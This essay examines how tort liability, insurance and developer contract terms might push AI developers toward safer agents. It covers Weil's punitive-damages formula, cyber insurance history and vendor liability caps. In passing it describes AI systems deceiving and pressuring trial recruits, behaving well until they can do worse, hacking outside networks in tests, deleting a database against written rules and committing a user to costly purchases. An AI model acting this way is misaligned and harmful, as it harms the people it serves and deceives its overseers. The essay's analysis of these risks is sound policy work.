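A developer whose AI system killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid all the damages, and if the system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would be impossible. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such a catastrophe when their systems cause smaller, related harms.

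Weil imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. Nobody wanted the system to behave like this. Weil regards the case as a near miss, because a system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. The court would award the patients compensation, plus punitive damages that go beyond their losses.

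Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. *C*ₚ is this victim's compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total harm the developer could expect to compensate. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

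Suppose releasing the system creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would cause $6 trillion in harm, so *N* is $6 million. The system is also certain to injure two patients, who lose $500,000 each. It deceives one into joining the trial, which has an *E*ₚ of 1, and gives the other a wrong dose through a data-entry error, which has an *E*ₚ of 0.2. The average *E*ₚ is 0.6.

- The deceived patient receives $6 million × 0.5 × (1 / 0.6) = $5 million.
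- The patient with the wrong dose receives $6 million × 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.6) = $1 million.

These awards add up to $6 million, the expected cost of the catastrophe. The developer also owes the two patients $1 million in ordinary compensation. A patch that prevented the data error but left the catastrophic risk unchanged would have saved the developer only $500,000, because the deceived patient would then receive the whole $6 million. Halving the catastrophic risk would have saved the developer $3 million, even if both injuries had still happened.

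The weak point is that the developer pays nothing if it prevents both injuries but leaves the catastrophic risk alone, because nobody can sue. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate the injuries that warn of a danger without doing much about the danger itself. Weil replies that courts should weigh heavily how closely each injury is related to the catastrophe. This helps courts choose between injuries, but it doesn't help if a company has trained its system to misbehave only when the stakes are high enough.

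Near misses must also be much more common than catastrophes, because a developer can pay only a limited amount for each one. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest loss a company can insure. If a company can insure up to $10 billion, that is $10 trillion, or a million lives at the regulators' figure of about $10 million per life. With ten near misses per catastrophe, it is $100 billion, or about 10,000 lives.

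Someone also has to estimate *N*. Weil suggests testing whether a model is capable of causing disaster in particular ways and how likely it would be to do so, with rival experts presenting their figures to a jury. Weil thinks juries needn't be precise, provided they don't consistently err in one direction. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also points out that any programme to reduce AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is. But a regulator who requires a safeguard can work with a rough estimate, while a court has to set a specific sum. If the experts disagree by a factor of ten about a one-in-a-million risk, the $6 million award could be $600,000 or $60 million.

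Existing US law would block most of this. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Constitution also limits how far those damages can exceed the victim's compensation, and the deceived patient's award would be ten times the compensation.

### The law in December 2026

Existing law is much more limited. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States.

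**False statements.** On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the summaries had associated two publishers with scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and, according to DW, rejected the defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that Google faces fines of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims.

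The ruling is a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal. The publishers had written to Google before suing, so Google knew about the error. The order gives Google a reason to correct falsehoods that people report, but it awards no damages for harm already done. Other plaintiffs want compensation. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI summary that it says falsely linked it to a state lawsuit about deceptive sales practices. Schneier cites the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who sued in Ontario after Google's AI falsely identified MacIsaac as a sex offender.

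Several US families have sued chatbot makers after a relative's suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the case, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with four related ones. OpenAI faces a larger group of suits, including seven filed on one day in November 2025. Another concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. A settlement costs a company money but leaves no ruling on what care the company owed.

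California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but Yao notes that it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. Courts have begun to settle that case by case. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make the vendor directly liable. In March 2026 another federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts. The agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. That case has gone to an appeals court.

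Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, rejects the idea that an agent can go "rogue". He said at an event in Austin on 25 September that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what somebody had told it to do (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). The PocketOS deletion doesn't fit that description well, because the agent broke its written safety rules, though it used only the access it had. Ferguson wants to rely on the agency's existing powers. But as a commissioner in 2024, he opposed holding an AI writing service responsible merely because customers could use it to write fake reviews. His remarks suggest how the agency may act, but they don't bind courts.

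The question became more urgent in 2026, when models from several leading developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports that lawsuits are possible but that prosecutors would face a very high burden, because nothing suggests that anyone designed the models to hack those networks. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to leaving a tiger's cage unlocked. His comparison implies a negligence test, under which the owner is at fault for not locking the cage, whereas Weil's rule would make the owner pay even if the cage had been locked.

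The EU has moved closest to strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness, and a court can presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. The directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It would not have compensated PocketOS for losing its business records or Air Canada's customer for an expensive ticket. A maker can also escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

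US senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would let people sue AI developers under federal rules modelled on product liability. But Congress also considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which could have weakened state liability rules. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025.

### Losses that never reach a court

Even under a strong liability rule, victims can't claim for some losses. Most mistakes by business agents cost money without injuring anyone or damaging physical property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and negligence law usually doesn't compensate it. Ramakrishnan imagines a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing US negligence law, the customer probably couldn't recover from the developer or anybody else. The Air Canada passenger succeeded through one of the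 narrow exceptions, which covers careless statements that somebody reasonably relies on.

Yao describes a real case of this kind. In 2026 Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't afford that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take reasonable care that their agents don't do anything that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. That duty would cover the dishonest sales agent, but perhaps not Heyneman's, which seems to have exceeded its instructions without deceiving anyone.

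Liability can also fail to deter small losses. If each failure costs a victim $400 and a lawsuit costs more, nobody sues, even if the company could have prevented the failure for $4. Shavell's standard remedy is to raise the damages. If only one victim in ten makes the company pay, each successful claim should bring ten times the loss, or $4,000. This restores the company's incentive to prevent failures only if some victims sue, and it requires a court to estimate how many don't.

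Causation is hard to prove when a model, a vendor's instructions and a deployer's permissions all contributed to a failure. Weil told Filan that in most US states, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, which must then recover the others' shares from them. This spares the victim from working out who did what, but it doesn't necessarily fix the incentive. Once the companies have divided the damages, each may again bear too little of the loss to justify buying the $30,000 fix alone.

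### Slower progress and less openness

Weil (2025) wrote *The Case for AI Liability* in reply to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, who thinks that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. Weil argues that liability slows a product down only when its likely harm begins to rival its benefits, which is when society should want caution. Schneier similarly accepts that liability may make some uses of agents unprofitable. Tests found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI summaries, which Schneier calculates would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. He thinks users would benefit if liability forced Google to make harmful ones very rare.

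Weil's reply assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits, which Ramakrishnan disputes. Suppose the agent that earns its company $50,000 a year also improves free software used by thousands of strangers, and the improvements are worth $60,000 to them. The fix and the remaining harm cost $70,000, so the agent produces a net benefit of $40,000. But under strict liability the company loses $20,000, so it switches the agent off. Under negligence, it could keep the agent running. The objection is strongest for agents that do a lot of good their companies aren't paid for, and weakest for one that handles a single company's refunds. Weil also admits that strict rules in one country could drive developers to another, though they would remain liable for harm to people in the first.

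Under negligence law, an internal test that revealed a danger may become the victim's best evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on developers to find them. A company might also keep records mainly to defend itself. Yao would try to make those records useful by having courts consult the log of an agent's actions to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Developers would have to build agents that check their limits, admit uncertainty and keep such logs. Those requirements come close to honest reporting and staying within permissions, two of the properties that safety researchers want.

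Strict liability removes part of the problem, because a company that didn't look for a danger still pays for the harm. The punitive damages Weil proposes bring some of the problem back, because they depend on the risk the developer knew about. Weil would also count what the developer should have known, but a court can't easily tell what a test nobody ran would have shown. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating their models' risks properly before any harm occurs.

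## The case that these pressures reach only measurable failures

If the law made companies pay for more of the harm their agents do, many companies would insure against it. Companies bought insurance against data breaches in the 2000s, when new laws made them tell people about stolen data and lawsuits followed. Liability makes an insured company more careful only if the insurer requires safer agents or charges lower premiums for them. Some legal scholars doubt that insurers will do either for most of the ways agents fail.

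The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the general argument in 2022. They oppose what they call the "regulation thesis", the view that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard. They object that insurers get credit for undoing damage that insurance itself causes. Trout borrows their term and tries to answer their argument.

An uninsured company might spend $30,000 on a fix that cuts its agent's losses from $80,000 to $40,000. If it then buys full cover at a fixed price and drops the fix, losses return to $80,000. The insurer can bring them back down to $40,000 by making the fix a condition of cover. This halves the insurer's claims, but the agent is no safer than it was before the company bought insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz regard this as damage control, and think that nearly everything insurers do about moral hazard is of this kind. To make the agent safer than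 it was without insurance, an insurer has to find a precaution that the company wouldn't have taken on its own. Trout says this sometimes happens, and nobody disputes that, but there is disagreement about how often.

### What an insurer would need

Insurers do best with accidents that are frequent and hard to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to handle self-driving cars fairly well, because crashes are public and insurers can count them. An agent that quotes a wrong price or orders supplies nobody wanted leaves much less of a public record, and its owner often has no duty to report the mistake. When a criminal uses an AI tool to write an attack, the victim's insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

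Even with good records, an insurer has to know which safety measures to ask for. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Few insurers employ people who could inspect an agent, and brokers and customers press insurers to keep any inspection short.

An insurer can also make money without telling safe customers from risky ones. The insurer that charged a safer and a riskier company the same $60,000 risked losing the safer one, but if both need insurance to win contracts, both will stay and their premiums will cover the expected claims. A company that buys the $30,000 fix still pays $60,000 for insurance, so it has no reason to buy the fix. The insurer would have to change its prices only if a rival learned to pick out the safer customers.

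Insurers have the least leverage over the largest developers. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, which would leave them with no outside insurer to satisfy.

*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues, more cynically, that when insurers pay ransoms to hackers, the money funds more attacks, which bring in more customers. On this view, insurers might even take steps that increase the risk. That is speculative, and other researchers think cyber insurers have little power over ransomware in either direction. But insurers do need some risk to remain, because nobody buys cover against a risk that no longer exists.

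### Research that rivals can copy

An insurer that pays for research into what makes agents safe can't easily keep the results to itself. Economists call this a free-rider problem.

Suppose nobody yet knows which fix would halve the $80,000 of losses. An insurer with 100 such customers spends $500,000 finding out and requires the fix, which cuts expected claims to $40,000 per customer. To recover its research costs within a year, it has to charge each customer $45,000. A rival copies the requirement and charges $40,000. The first insurer must either match that price and lose the $500,000, or lose its customers. If it expects this, it won't do the research, even though 1,000 companies using the $30,000 fix would together be $10 million a year better off.

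Insurers can't keep such a requirement secret because they have to tell their customers about it. Adriko and Nurse (2024) report in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* that insurers tend to compare their application forms with other insurers'. US insurers also file questionnaires and pricing formulas with state regulators, and researchers have collected these filings.

An insurer with a long head start or a large market share might recover what it spends on research, and insurers have sometimes paid for research together, as they did when they founded Underwriters Laboratories. Stricter liability wouldn't solve the funding problem, though. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, an enthusiastic supporter of liability accepts that it is a poor tool for producing safety research, because research is a public good.

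Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major AI developers for catastrophes. It would have no direct rivals to copy its research. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear by itself, and wants a law that requires developers to buy this cover and stops each of them from setting up its own insurer.

### The record of cyber insurance

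Cyber insurance, which covers losses from data theft, ransomware and other attacks on computers, is the closest test of these arguments. Like insurance for AI agents, it deals with complicated software and fast-changing dangers, and people once hoped it would make companies safer.

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting in Washington on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that insurers were expected to learn from claims which defences worked, give discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could. By 2020 at least four million US firms had cyber cover, twice as many as four years earlier.

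Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and several co-authors studied the insurers by collecting more than 180 filings from 2007 to 2017, including 44 security questionnaires and 96 pricing schedules, according to slides on the Federal Trade Commission's website. The insurers largely agreed on what to cover. The first five policies the researchers read already contained every type of covered loss, according to an account published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

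Insurers agreed much less on how to set the price. Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017) quotes the researchers' finding that many policies used a simple flat rate based on expected loss, which gives a company no reward for better security. Insurers' questionnaires were sometimes long, but they collected little information about the security of a customer's suppliers, where many breaches had started.

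Daniel Woods, a computer scientist now at the University of Edinburgh, led an earlier study of 24 American and British application forms from 2008 to 2016. According to Adriko and Nurse, it found that insurers concentrated on defences against losses they would have to pay for, such as malware protection, backups and encryption, and put less emphasis on whether a company kept a list of its hardware and software or had configured them securely. This is some of the most direct evidence for the sceptics' view of agents, because it shows insurers focusing on the losses that lead to claims.

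Adriko and Nurse then compared 68 newer forms with three well-known security standards. The forms covered some areas reasonably well but neglected many recommended practices, particularly in governance and in responding to and recovering from attacks. Adriko and Nurse found the forms through online searches and assumed that the standards describe good practice. Some insurers follow up with interviews, visits or automated scans, so the study may understate what they know by the time they sell a policy.

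A company can mislead an insurer even when it answers a form honestly. It may say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff write that because such details are hard to check, most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry.

### After the ransomware losses

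A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums and became stricter about security. Many now require multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard, though it dates those worries to the 2010s, before the worst ransomware losses. Interviews with security professionals in Sweden also found that insurers impose security requirements, and UK research found less conclusive evidence of the same.

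Insurers had little evidence for choosing these requirements. One underwriter who overhauled a company's approach to ransomware in 2020 later told researchers that "candidly, it was from my understanding and not from real data". Companies that fail the requirements can also be left without cover. These may be the companies with the weakest security, and they then have no insurer asking them to improve.

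The research gives strong reasons to think that insurers did a poor job of rewarding security, but weaker evidence about their effect on the number of breaches. Talesh, a law professor and sociologist, concludes in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* that the security services insurers offer are "largely symbolic" and don't do much to protect data. The interviews, observation and documents behind that conclusion are good evidence about how insurers behave, but they can't show how many breaches customers would have suffered without insurance. Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones wouldn't settle the question either, unless the comparison allowed for the possibility that more careful or more worried companies buy more insurance.

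### When lawyers run the investigation

Legal confidentiality can keep insurers from learning as much from their claims as expected. A company that suffers a cyberattack typically calls a hotline run by a law firm, which recommends technical investigators from the insurer's approved list. The lawyers often hire the investigators themselves, so that a court will be more likely to treat the findings as confidential.

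For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people about this arrangement, including 28 lawyers, 20 investigators and 16 people from the insurance business. Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommendations in writing. A written recommendation could help a plaintiff argue that the company should have taken the precaution earlier. One lawyer used to get a written report in 75% of cases, but went without one at least 75% of the time after a court ruling about a report on a breach at the bank Capital One. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

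An insurer could insist on seeing a report on a cyber breach before it pays. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) gives two main reasons why insurers rarely did. First, the insurer usually pays for any lawsuit that follows, so a damaging report would cost it money. Second, a demanding insurer might lose customers. Some insurers also wouldn't have known what to do with a report. Practice was beginning to change, and one insurer had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over every report.

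These insurers accepted knowing less about future attacks in order to strengthen their defence in the current case. That may often have been a poor trade-off, because few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could start by asking for reports on minor incidents that are unlikely to reach court.

Their study also found that insurers did well at negotiating down investigators' fees, typically by about 30%, and at giving small companies a response plan that many would otherwise have lacked. Insurers could see these costs on every claim, but had to guess how much loss a particular defence had prevented.

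An agent's log would be easier to preserve than an investigator's report, since the software can create it before lawyers are involved. But the log might show only that an agent deleted a database. Finding out why it did, and whether other customers' agents would too, takes an investigation that lawyers could restrict in the same way.

### The prediction for AI agents

Schwarcz and Wolff predict that AI insurers will also base prices on a customer's size and industry, and will do more to limit customers' liability than to reduce their risk. They expect some insurers to require "symbolic safeguards", which look good to a court or regulator but don't make the system much safer.

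For AI agents, this implies that insurance and liability will lead companies to spend money preventing a failure only if it causes a provable loss, somebody has the right and a reason to claim for it, and a policy covers the claim. Inventing a refund can meet all three conditions. Hiding a harmless mistake, or exceeding permissions without costing anyone money, meets none. Agents would therefore become better at reporting honestly and staying within their permissions mainly where doing so happens to prevent claims. Companies will also pay for paperwork that shows they took care.

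Suppose an insurer asks on its application form whether a vendor has a written policy on human oversight of its agents. Writing the policy costs $5,000, and building a system that makes the agent stop and ask for approval costs $30,000. If the insurer charges the same premium for either, it gives the vendor a reason to write the policy but not to build the system. The vendor may still build it to please customers or to avoid losses below its deductible, so the prediction doesn't imply that agents will stay unreliable.

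Evidence could prove the sceptics wrong. For example, two companies of the same size in the same industry might pay clearly different premiums because one has a safer agent, or insurers might start paying to find and fix dangerous behaviour that has never led to a claim.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and test their systems before any harm occurs. They praise California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI companies report risks and safeguards but caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. They also regret that the United States waited until 2022 to require reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, two decades after California's first data breach law. But they admit that regulators share many of insurers' problems, including not knowing which safeguards work. Reporting rules would help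 both regulators and insurers. EconoFact likewise argued in 2026 that better disclosure could widen the range of AI risks insurers can price.

### The supporters' reply

Cyber insurers tightened their requirements once losses rose. Supporters of insurance can argue that insurers were slow because cyber cover was profitable until ransomware spread, and that large losses from agents would make them act sooner. That is plausible for losses that turn into claims, but less reassuring about a danger whose first claim would be a catastrophe.

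Their second reply is that insurers can test agents directly. Trout and colleagues would use the scores to set prices. Insurers would also work with model suppliers to monitor each customer's safeguards, and would encourage or require an investigator's report before settling a major claim. Romanosky, who documented cyber insurers' crude pricing, is a co-author of this plan to avoid it, though the report says its co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

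*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) agrees with AIUC that insurers are better judges than auditors because they have money at stake. But many cyber insurers relied on questionnaires even though they had money at stake too. Cost was probably one reason. The FTC slides give typical cyber premiums of $10,000 to $25,000, which leaves little for an expert inspection. Automated tests of agents could be far cheaper, especially if many customers use the same model.

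Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the insurance market to meet companies' need for cover, as it has for other new kinds of liability. This is compatible with Abraham's earlier doubts, since an insurer can pay for an agent's mistakes without making them less frequent.

Better tests would let insurers price more kinds of failure, and the sceptics' argument is weaker wherever a test predicts losses well. But an insurer deciding what to test gains most by testing for failures that lead to claims under its own policies. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether an agent behaves the same when it isn't monitored, unless it expects the difference to affect its claims.

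## Whether contracts leave the cost with the company that can fix the agent

A company that deploys an AI agent normally has a contract with whoever sold it, and that contract sets how any loss is divided before an insurer or a court gets involved. It could place the loss on the developer, which can change the model, or leave it with the deployer, which can only change how it uses the agent. The largest developers' standard terms mostly leave it with the deployer. Those developers also promise so little about an agent's behaviour that a customer may struggle to show a breach of contract.

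### What the developers promise

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its model's outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and when a human should review it. They must also warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

OpenAI went a little further in its May 2025 services agreement, promising that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation described an agent as asking for approval before every purchase, a purchase without approval might break the contract. But OpenAI writes the documentation, so it can describe its agents more cautiously. It also did not promise that outputs would be accurate or that it would correct defects.

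Microsoft sells both online services and the work of its own consultants under its customer agreement. In a 2025 copy of the agreement, Microsoft promises that its consultants will work with the care and skill expected in their industry. For an online service, it promises only to meet the service-level agreement, which for cloud software usually covers whether the service is running. Microsoft therefore promises professional care when its consultants sort out a customer's invoices, but not when the customer gives the same job to an online agent.

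Google Cloud disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, an automated summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The version dated 12 October 2026 also extended many of Google's restrictions on customers to AI agents.

| Developer | Promise about performance | Most it owes a customer | Outsiders' claims it covers | Outsiders' claims the customer covers |
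|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None for outputs | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Customer's inputs and data; prohibited uses |
| OpenAI | Service matches its documentation | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Customer's applications and content; breaches of the agreement |
| Microsoft | Service meets its service-level agreement | 12 months' fees for that product | Intellectual property | Customer's data that infringes; any use that breaks the law or harms others |
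| Google Cloud | Disclaims all warranties | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Customer's data and applications; prohibited uses, including by agents |

Some newer clauses deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for whatever agents do on their behalf. Customers must set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions, and take up any mistaken purchase with their bank or payment provider. Terms like these would not have helped Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos. Microsoft likewise makes customers responsible for the design and use of any agent they build with its AI services, apparently including agents based on Microsoft's own templates.

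### Recovering a $2 million loss

Suppose a deployer pays $120,000 a year for an agent, and one mistake by the agent costs the deployer $2 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the deployer can recover at most $120,000 from the vendor, or 6% of the loss.

The deployer may get less under a cap like Anthropic's, which counts only the fees a customer has paid in the previous 12 months. If the deployer pays monthly and the mistake comes just after its first payment of $10,000, the cap would be $10,000, or 0.5% of the loss. The cap is therefore lowest for new customers, which have had the least time to learn which tasks not to give the agent. Microsoft calculates its cap separately for each product, so spending $5 million a year on other Microsoft software doesn't raise a customer's cap for a $120,000 agent.

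The developers also exclude some kinds of loss entirely. Anthropic excludes indirect losses and lists lost profits, revenue and data among them. Microsoft excludes lost profits "whether direct or indirect", as well as lost business information and business interruption. OpenAI excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, but its list doesn't mention data, so a customer might argue that the cost of restoring a database is a direct loss. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* reports the same exclusion and 12-month cap in the 1 January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement.

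Suppose the $2 million consists of $1.6 million in lost sales, $300,000 in lost data and $100,000 in refunds that the agent sent to the wrong people. Under a contract that excludes claims for lost sales and lost data, the deployer could claim only the $100,000. PocketOS's losses were mainly disruption and missing reservations, so a clause like Microsoft's could have prevented it from recovering anything.

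All of this assumes that the vendor broke a promise. A vendor with many customers, such as Cursor, may pay a developer millions of dollars a year, so the cap on what it could recover from the developer would also be in the millions, enough to cover one customer's $2 million loss. But if the developer supplied the outputs "as is", a wrong output doesn't break a promise. Cursor could try to sue for negligence instead, but courts usually don't compensate pure economic loss in such cases, and Anthropic applies its cap and exclusions to negligence as well.

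OpenAI and Microsoft lift their liability caps for gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than ordinary negligence. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exception from OpenAI's January 2026 agreement. The exception might apply to a vendor that knew its agent was deleting databases and kept selling it unchanged. That gives the vendor a strong reason to fix failures it knows about, but less reason to look for others. Anthropic's standard terms don't have this exception, though their limits apply only as far as the law allows.

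If OpenAI breaks its security commitments, a customer can claim indirect as well as direct losses, but only up to the liability cap. OpenAI makes no similar exception for inaccurate output or for an agent that exceeds its permissions.

A cap changes which repairs a vendor will pay for. Suppose the $2 million mistake has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, and the vendor could prevent it for $5,000 a year. The repair would avoid an expected loss of $20,000 a year. But without it, the vendor would expect to pay at most $1,200 a year in damages, so making the repair would leave the vendor at least $3,800 a year worse off. If the same mistake could cost $20 million, the vendor's expected payment would not change. The contract therefore gives the vendor some reason to make the mistake rarer but none to reduce the damage from $20 million to $2 million, even though limiting the damage from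 failures is part of making an agent reliable.

### When outsiders sue the developer

A contract between a developer and a deployer can't take away an outsider's right to sue the developer, but it can make the deployer pay the developer back. Microsoft's customers agree to defend the company against claims that their use of a product "violates the law or harms a third party", and to pay any resulting judgment. The cap on liability doesn't apply to this duty.

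Suppose a bank builds an agent on a Microsoft service and the agent wrongly closes thousands of accounts. The account holders sue Microsoft and win $2 million. If the clause covers their claims, the bank pays all of it. If the bank had lost the $2 million itself, it could have recovered no more than a year's fees from Microsoft.

Microsoft's terms are even stricter for uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical or environmental damage. The customer must cover all of Microsoft's damages and legal fees, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. An older agreement, dated March 2019 and still on Microsoft's website in September 2026, requires customers to defend Microsoft only against claims about intellectual property and prohibited uses.

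OpenAI's customers cover claims related to their own applications, which would normally include an agent a vendor builds on OpenAI's models. Anthropic asks the least of the four, since its customers cover only claims about their inputs and data or about prohibited uses.

These clauses may weaken strict liability as a way to make developers more careful. A court could order the developer to pay, and the developer could then recover the money from its customer. The developer would bear the cost only if the customer couldn't pay or had refused the clause, or if lawmakers had banned it. The developer might still feel some pressure, because a customer facing unlimited claims has a good reason to choose the safest model, provided it can tell which one that is.

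Anthropic and OpenAI also require business customers to settle most disputes by arbitration, and Anthropic's customers give up the right to join a class action. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers and insurers learn little from it. If a faulty update costs each of a hundred deployers $5,000, few will think it worth bringing a case alone.

### Why copyright is different

All four developers do accept one large risk. If somebody sues a customer for copyright infringement over a model's output, the developer will generally defend the customer and pay the damages, though this promise would not cover a deleted database. OpenAI's promise has no cap. Google Cloud also covers claims about its training data, but it covers output only from listed products, which for models such as Gemini include generally available versions but not previews.

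The copyright promises also require customers to take care. Microsoft's customers lose the protection if they switch off its content filters. On products with adjustable safety settings, they must also put in place the safeguards listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, concludes that few customers will meet these conditions.

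Customers can also struggle to work out what the promise covers. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that in June, without announcing the change, Microsoft removed a sentence naming Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as a covered product. The tool is still covered because a separate documentation page lists it. But customers that connect an outside model to Copilot Studio lose the cover for that model's output, unless the model runs in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and meets further conditions.

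Control is probably part of the reason a developer would accept unlimited copyright claims but not claims for an agent's mistakes. The developer chooses the training data and designs the filters, and a copyright claim looks much the same whichever customer published the output. The damage from a mistaken deletion, however, depends heavily on what the deployer let the agent access. Sales also matter. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, describes Microsoft's copyright commitment as a selling point with large companies.

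A developer could make a similar promise to pay, up to a stated sum, when an agent does something that its settings prohibited, provided the deployer had kept the required safeguards on. The deployer would remain responsible for the permissions it chose to give. Such a promise would directly reward developers for agents that stay within their permissions, a property that safety researchers want. The two sides would have to define a prohibition carefully, because an agent can break written rules without exceeding its access, as the PocketOS agent did.

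### Promises about uptime

A service-level agreement sets a measurable standard for a service and the compensation for missing it. For cloud software, the standard is usually uptime, the share of time the service is available, and sometimes latency, the delay before it responds. The compensation is usually a service credit, a discount on a later bill.

Suppose a vendor promises 99.9% uptime and a 10% credit for any month it falls short. In a 30-day month, the agent can be unavailable for 43 minutes without penalty. If it is down for three hours, a deployer that pays $10,000 a month gets $1,000 off. If the agent runs all month and invents $50,000 of refunds, the deployer gets no credit, because the vendor met its uptime target.

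Credits like these can even penalise a vendor for switching off a misbehaving agent. The vendor may owe the $1,000 if the agent is off for three hours, but it owes nothing if it leaves the agent running. Contracts can make an exception for emergencies. Anthropic, for example, accepts no liability for losses that result when it suspends a service because of an attack or a risk to the service.

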